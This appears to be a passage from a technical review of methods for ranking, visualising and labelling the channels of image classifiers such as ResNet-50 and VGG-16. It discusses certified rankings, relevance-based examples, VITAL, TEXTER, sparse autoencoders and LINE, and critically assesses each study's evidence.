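The class score alone isn't a good substitute. Kwon and colleagues report a fall from 17.2 to 6.4, which wouldn't change any classifications if the other classes' scores fell just as much. Recording accuracy and the gap between the class score and the highest rival score avoids both problems.

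### Would other photographs give the same list?

Even if the top channels matter to the network, their ranks may depend partly on the particular photographs used. The simplest check is to rank the channels again with a different sample. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method works with any ranking method that selects a top share of the channels in each layer. In their main vision experiments, they ranked the 3,840 channels at the ends of ResNet-101's four stages, using 100 ImageNet classes and 50 photographs per class.

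For each class, the program deletes each photograph with a probability of 60% and ranks the channels using the 20 or so that remain. It does this 1,000 times and counts how often each channel makes the list. A channel is "certified in" if a statistical test shows that it would make the list more than 95% of the time, and "certified out" if the test shows that it would miss the list more than 95% of the time. The program leaves out any channel that meets neither standard.

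The guarantee follows from the random deletions. If someone replaces one of the 50 photographs, the program will delete the replacement in 60% of the runs, and those runs are unaffected. At worst, the change reverses the result in the other 40%. A channel that made the list in 95% of the runs will then still make it in at least

$$0.95-(1-0.6)=0.55$$

or 55% of them, which is a majority. If two photographs change, the program deletes both in only $0.6^2=36\%$ of the runs, and the lower limit drops to 31%. The main vision results therefore guarantee stability only when one photograph in 50 is added, removed or replaced. Protection against more changes requires a higher deletion rate and so more photographs. With 1,000 photographs per class, the method still worked well when the guarantee covered 59 changes.

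The theorem states that a certified channel's status won't change, but the proof shows only that the channel keeps its majority. After one replacement, a channel could fall from 95% to 55% and lose its certification, though it could not become certified out.

The check takes little extra computation, because the program can calculate each channel's score on each photograph once and reuse it in all 1,000 runs. On one graphics card, the check took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for a single ranking.

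Anani and colleagues then ran a preservation test, setting every channel outside the list to zero. The table shows the average share of each class's photographs that the network assigned to that class, at the list size that worked best. Brackets show the share of channels kept. The ordinary lists come from the same relevance ranking without certification.

| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary list | Certified list |
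|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside the network's classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

Surprisingly, the network does much better with most of its channels switched off. Anani and colleagues think that certification removes channels that respond to misleading cues. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the dropped channels responded to hands and wrists.

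But they tested each reduced network only on photographs of its own class. Removing channels that support other classes makes the network more likely to choose the remaining one, whatever the photograph shows. The ImageNet-O results suggest that this happened. The paper describes those photographs as showing objects that belong to none of the network's classes, so a score of 98% means that the reduced networks nearly always give the label counted as correct, even though it is wrong. The two-way accuracy that Bau and colleagues used would have revealed the problem, because it also counts mistakes on photographs of other classes.

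A comparison of ranking methods supports the same conclusion. When Anani and colleagues ranked channels by activation instead of relevance, the certified lists reached only 82% on ImageNet. Activation doesn't favour channels that support the class, so we would expect less of this bias. The ImageNet test also reused the photographs that had produced the lists, which probably raised the scores somewhat.

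Their evidence on stability is more convincing. They made new lists from each of the other datasets and measured their overlap with the ImageNet lists by Jaccard similarity. The certified lists generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones, although the results for ImageNet-O varied widely. Two random lists that each keep 70% of the channels would already have an overlap of 0.54, but chance overlap is lower for smaller lists such as the certified ones, so it doesn't explain their advantage.

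A stable ranking can still be misleading. Certification removes cues that appear in only some of the photographs, but not those that appear in almost all of them. If almost all the photographs of tench show hands, for example, a channel for hands could be on the tench list in nearly every sample.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 40 times with different random deletions. The average overlap between the lists was 0.97, but the network and the photographs were the same each time. Retraining the network is a much harder test. Training starts from random weights, so channel 24 in one network has no particular connection to channel 24 in another. We would first have to match the channels, for example by running the same photographs through both networks and pairing the channels whose activations are most alike. If the top zebra channels in one network had no close match among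 the top zebra channels in the other, each ranking might still be right for its own network, but it would tell us little about how such networks recognise zebras in general.

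## What do pictures of the chosen channels show, and can automatic labels replace the choice?

Once a ranking has passed its tests, the researcher can look at the top-ranked channels. As Casacuberta and colleagues note, a channel's synthesised image is the same for every class, so a channel for white lines that ranks high for both zebras and spiders' webs has the same picture for both. The picture shows what activates the channel, and a good ranking shows that the class depends on that channel, but neither shows what the channel responds to in photographs of that class.

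### Choosing example photographs by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues address this with relevance maximisation. Instead of the photographs on which a channel is most active, they show the ones on which it is most relevant to a chosen class. They propagate the score for class $c$ backwards through the network, as in their ranking, and add up the channel's relevance over all positions $(u,v)$ of its map:

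$$T_k^c(x)=\sum_{u,v}R_k^c(u,v;x)$$

The photographs with the highest $T_k^c$ become the examples. A channel can therefore have a different set of examples for each class. Achtibat and colleagues also mask each photograph to show only the part where the channel's relevance lies.

Achtibat and colleagues' best example is channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16, one of the channels that responded to the watermark on the photograph of a safe. Its top-activating images suggest that it detects white strokes, while the most relevant images suggest that the network uses it to detect written characters. They then searched for the classes to which the channel was most relevant. It picked up similar watermarks in images of safes, whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, whiskers in images of pumas, and threads in images of spiders' webs.

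"White strokes" accurately describes the channel in all these cases, but the label wouldn't distinguish the network's legitimate use of the channel for pumas from its use as a shortcut for can openers. This difference matters when repairing the network. Achtibat and colleagues warn that removing such a channel could harm the classes that use it properly, and suggest correcting only the affected classes.

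Relevance maximisation doesn't always pick different examples from activation maximisation. In the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, a channel's relevance to a class under the basic rule is its weight times its mean activation, $w_k^c\bar A_k(x)$. The weight is the same for every photograph, so if it is positive, sorting the whole dataset by relevance to one class gives the same order as sorting by mean activation. If it is negative, the "most relevant" photographs are the ones on which the channel is least active. In that layer, it is simpler to take the photographs of the class that activate the channel most. The method is more useful in earlier layers, where a channel's effect depends on what else is in the photograph.

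Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on people recruited online. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants saw an explanation of a prediction and judged whether the border had affected it. Each explanation method had 25 participants, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't |
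|---|---|---|
| Relevant channels with example photographs | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients, shown as a heatmap | 54% | 50% |

Participants who saw the integrated-gradients heatmaps were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than guessing. Those who saw the channels and photographs rated their explanations the least clear. The experiment supports showing people channels with examples instead of a single heatmap. It doesn't test whether examples chosen by relevance are better than those chosen by activation, because no group saw the same channels with top-activating images.

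### Dumbbells and bare arms

Ordinary pictures of channels can be revealing if the channels are well chosen. Ghorbani and Zou show a synthesised image and five top-activating photographs for two of the channels in Inception-v3 that matter most for recognising dumbbells. One responds to dumbbell shapes and the other to people with visible arms, probably because dumbbells and arms often appear together in photographs.

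Someone searching through 17,216 pictures for anything to do with dumbbells would have passed over a picture of arms. The arms channel was found because Neuron Shapley gave it a high value for dumbbells, meaning that the network recognises fewer of them without it. This is stronger evidence than Summit's about hands and the tench, which rested on firing strength alone.

The description of the channel is less certain than its importance. "People with visible arms" is an interpretation of five photographs and a synthesised image, and the channel might instead respond to bare skin, sleeveless tops or bent elbows. Ghorbani and Zou also don't report how much removing this channel alone affects the recognition of dumbbells. One could test both by switching the channel off and comparing the classifier's results on photographs of dumbbells on a rack and photographs of people lifting them.

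One of the critical channels for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. The channels that matter most to the network as a whole are harder to describe. Many are in the early layers, and Ghorbani and Zou interpret them as contrasts, such as white against black or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. To show each contrast, they include the photographs that produce the most negative responses as well as the most positive. Class-specific channels are more common in the deeper layers, so a class-specific ranking tends to select channels that are easier to recognise from a picture.

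### Can the pictures be trusted?

Pictures are least reliable for polysemantic channels, such as the one in ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Suppose clocks raise its activation to 10 and cauliflowers raise it to 7. Its nine top-activating images might then all show clocks, and a synthesised image would probably look like a clock too. If the channel ranked high for cauliflower, the researcher might conclude that the network confuses vegetables with clocks. Selecting images by the channel's relevance to the cauliflower score, instead of by its activation, should bring up the cauliflowers.

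People also learn less from synthesised images than from photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) reported this result two years before the comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

Someone can also manipulate synthesised images deliberately. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualisation produced arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks behaved on photographs. This is possible because the optimiser passes through images unlike any photograph, and a network can respond to those images differently. Most researchers studying their own network needn't worry about sabotage, but the same difference in behaviour may also occur without tampering.

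Newer methods are therefore designed to keep the synthesised image close to real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image that produces about the same distribution of activations inside the network as a set of reference photographs, instead of the highest possible activation. For a hidden channel, the references are the crops from different photographs that activate it most.

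To compare the two, the program takes the activation map of each channel $j$ in a few chosen layers and sorts its $P$ values from lowest to highest. It does the same for the reference images and averages their sorted lists. The image $x$ should minimise

$$L(x)=\sum_j\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(a_{j,(i)}(x)-r_{j,(i)}\big)^2$$

where $a_{j,(i)}(x)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for the new image and $r_{j,(i)}$ is the corresponding average for the references. Sorting discards the positions, so the new image needn't have its stripes in the same place as the references. It does need about as many of them. If a stripe channel is active over a third of the map in real photographs, an image covered entirely in stripes will have a high loss. This discourages the repeated patterns that spoil many synthesised images.

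The references may also contain things unrelated to the channel, such as grass behind an animal's ear. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the channel they want to picture, so that matching the grass matters little.

The main tests of the method used pictures of whole classes. The table gives results for ResNet-50. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, was not used to make the pictures.

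| Pictures of ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Method of Olah and colleagues (2017) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

The CLIP results are more convincing because an image that fools one network usually doesn't fool another. ResNet-50 recognizes DeepInversion's pictures much better than CLIP does. VITAL's pictures do almost as well as photographs.

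Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well pictures of classes matched the class names, and how well pictures of hidden channels matched the image crops that excite those channels. In both tasks, VITAL's pictures received roughly ten times as many high ratings as those from the other methods. Participants also described pictures of classes in their own words without seeing the names. A language model scored how similar each description was to the correct class, with 1 meaning identical, and the median score was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL.

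The rating task for hidden channels favours VITAL, because the method builds each picture to resemble real crops. The result doesn't show that people who see the picture can predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. VITAL also loses part of the original advantage of synthesising images. Because it takes its target from real crops, it has to rely on the relevance calculation to separate what excites a channel from what happens to appear alongside it.

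VITAL takes two to three minutes to make a picture of a hidden channel. At that speed, all 4,224 channels of VGG-16 would take six to nine days, and the top five channels in each of its 13 layers would take about three hours. With a method this slow, a ranking saves a good deal of computer time as well as human attention.

Görgün and colleagues use the method to make pictures of the three channels in ResNet-50's last hidden layer that are most relevant to a class. The zebra class depends on channels for stripes and fur texture, and a dog class on channels for legs, ears and particular colours. The pineapple class depends on channels that seem to detect groups of fruit. They take this as a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. This is the same problem as in the dumbbell example, but here they did not remove the channels to test whether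 the network recognised fewer pineapples.

### One picture for a group of channels

The top channels for a class act together, so another option is to synthesise one image for all of them. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, do this with a method called TEXTER. For a given photograph, they use integrated gradients to find the six channels that contribute most to the score of the predicted class. If $U$ is this set of six, they look for the image

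$$x^*=\arg\max_x\Big[\sum_{k\in U}a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\Big]$$

where $R$ again penalises unnatural images. Unlike the picture of a single channel, this one changes with the class, because the class determines which six channels are in the sum.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked the pictures by running them through the network that had produced them. They used 1,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 each gave 92% of the pictures the same label as the original photograph. ResNet-50 was also more confident, on average, about the picture than about the photograph.

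Six channels are enough to produce an image that the network recognises, which is remarkable, but the test partly guarantees this result. In the last layer, a channel can raise a class's score only if its weight for that class is positive, so an image that excites the six channels will raise the score. The result shows that these channels can produce the prediction, but not that the network needed them for the original photograph. Comparing them with six other channels that have positive weights for the class would show how much the choice matters.

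The group picture also has drawbacks. Viewers can't tell which part of it belongs to which channel. The sum gives all six channels equal weight, so if one can reach an activation of 50 and the others only 5, the optimiser gains most by concentrating on that one, even if it contributed least to the score. Dividing each channel's activation by its typical value would help. The six channels also come from the ranking for a single photograph, so a picture for the whole class would need a ranking averaged over many.

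### More features than channels

Yamauchi and colleagues also ran their method on transformers, where it failed at first. For a vision transformer called ViT, only 11% of the pictures got the original label. They then replaced the individual activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Melander and colleagues trained on contributions. This one learns to rebuild the activations themselves. If $a$ is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes

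$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(a-b)\big),\qquad a\approx Dz$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ so that $Dz$ is as close as possible to $a$. Each feature corresponds to a combination of channels, given by a column of $D$.

| Network | Pictures with the original label, using channels or neurons | Using autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
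| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| ViT, trained without labels (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is crucial for transformers but not essential for convolutional networks, where the results are worse with it. On this evidence, researchers studying VGG-16 or ResNet-50 have no strong reason to switch from channels to autoencoder features. However, the test measures whether the network recognises the pictures, not whether people find the features easier to understand, so autoencoder features could still be better at separating the clocks from the cauliflowers.

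Autoencoders also leave more to choose from. They usually have more features than the layer has channels, so that each feature can specialise. Melander and colleagues used three times as many. At that ratio, VGG-16's 4,224 channels would become 12,672 features, and looking at each for 30 seconds would take 106 hours instead of 35.

The ranking methods carry over with little change. In a network whose class score is a weighted sum of the activations, we can substitute $a_k=\sum_jD_{kj}z_j+e_k$, where $e_k$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild:

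$$s_c=b_c+\sum_j z_j\Big(\sum_k w_k^cD_{kj}\Big)+\sum_k w_k^ce_k$$

The contribution of feature $j$ is its value $z_j$ times the sum in brackets, which acts as a weight for the class. The last term belongs to no feature, so if it is large, a ranking of features leaves out part of what the network uses. To ablate feature $j$, the researcher would set $z_j$ to zero, rebuild the activations, and put them back into the network.

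### Letting a program write the labels

If a program could describe every channel in words, people could search the descriptions instead of looking at pictures, and they might not need a ranking.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the latest labelling programs, which works on one channel at a time. The program starts with five ImageNet class names that activate the channel strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses the names and their scores to suggest a new concept. For example, if "strawberry" and "cherry" score well, it might suggest "red fruit". An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the channel's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the best three concepts, and the program keeps whichever label has scored highest. In one case, it started from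 labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting".

To test a label, Zaigrajew and colleagues generated images of what it describes and compared the channel's activations on them with its activations on control images. They measured the difference with the AUC, the probability that a random image of the label activates the channel more than a random control image, so 0.5 is chance. They also calculated the correlation between the channel's activation on each photograph in a dataset and a separate model's score for how well the photograph fits the label. The results are averages over 100 channels or neurons per network, mostly from the last layers.

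| Labelling method | AUC, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | AUC, all six networks | Correlation, all six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The AUC scores are high, and a quarter of LINE's labels came from the language model rather than the fixed list of class names. The comparison has two weaknesses. Part of LINE's lead comes from using the same image generator as the test, although LINE stayed ahead when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different generator. Describe-and-Dissect also scored lower on the two transformers because of a bug in its original code.

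The correlations are a more serious concern. LINE ranks first on this measure, but its correlation of 0.047 corresponds to only about 0.2% of the variance. That is weak support for Zaigrajew and colleagues' argument that its labels fit the full range of a channel's activations. Some of the weakness comes from the model that scores how well photographs fit the labels, and a label for something rare can't predict much about ordinary photographs. Even so, these labels identify something that strongly activates the channel but explain almost none of its response to ordinary photographs.

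Any single label will also be incomplete for a polysemantic channel, which responds to more than one thing. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may follow up only one of them. How often this matters depends on how many channels are polysemantic. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) judged this automatically. They gave GPT-5.4, which can interpret images, the 20 photographs that most excited a neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether the photographs reflected a single coherent feature.

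They compared neurons with and without a close match in a separately trained network, judging 500 of each at every model size. As the networks grew, the share of neurons that responded to one thing rose among the matched neurons and fell among the others. The matched neurons also became a smaller share of the network, because their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matched ones, so their share would fall by about 60%.

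These were neurons in transformers, and the results may not apply to convolutional channels. The judge also saw only the top 20 photographs, so a neuron that responds less strongly to something else could still pass. But if the trend holds, a single label will fit a smaller share of neurons in larger networks. Dravid and colleagues treat their measure as a guide to differences between groups of neurons rather than a way to certify individual ones.

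### What a label leaves out

If every channel in VGG-16 had an accurate description, a researcher could find all the stripe channels in seconds but still wouldn't know which of them affect the zebra score. LINE uses only a channel's activations and has no access to the network's weights or gradients, so nothing in its procedure connects the channel to any class.

Achtibat and colleagues studied four channels for buttons and keys that differed in their effect on the score for the "remote control" class. A labelling program might well label all four "buttons". More specific labels, such as "round buttons" and "computer keys", would help a person guess which channels support the class, but the guess would still need checking against the network.

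Labels help even less when the important channel has an unexpected label. Someone who searches for "dumbbell" won't find the channel for people with visible arms, and would search for "arm" only if they already suspected the problem. Ranking channels by their effect on the class brings up the arms channel even if no one suspects it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether the labelled object causes the channel to activate. They used an image editor to remove the object from a photograph and measured how the channel responded. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding channel to almost nothing. This is good evidence that the volcano excites the channel, although the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left traces that could affect the result. Testing whether the channel matters for the class "volcano" would instead require switching off the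 channel and leaving the photograph unchanged.

Labels are therefore more useful alongside a ranking than in place of one. If reading a label takes three seconds, someone can go through the top 500 channels for a class in 25 minutes, while 500 pictures at 30 seconds each would take over four hours. They could also add up the contributions of all the channels with similar labels. This would show that stripes matter for the zebra class even if the network spreads them over 20 channels that each rank modestly.

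TEXTER combines the two by choosing the channels first and then finding words for their joint picture. For a photograph of a cat on which an earlier method produced the word "cushions", it gives "whisker spots". However, its candidate descriptions come from models that are given the predicted class, with 100 from a language model and 30 from a model that is also given the photograph, so the result is likely to sound appropriate. When a network mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER's explanations for the snake class included "venomous look", and it is hard to imagine six channels detecting that. If no candidate mentions arms, TEXTER can't report that a network recognises dumbbells by them. A labeller such as LINE, which isn't given the class the researcher is interested in, has a better chance of finding an unexpected answer.

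Choosing channels before labelling them also reduces the computation. LINE generates 55 images per channel over ten rounds and a summary, not counting those for the starting labels, and image generation takes up 88% of its computing time. Labelling all the channels in VGG-16 would take about 232,000 images, while labelling only the top five in each layer would take fewer than 3,600.
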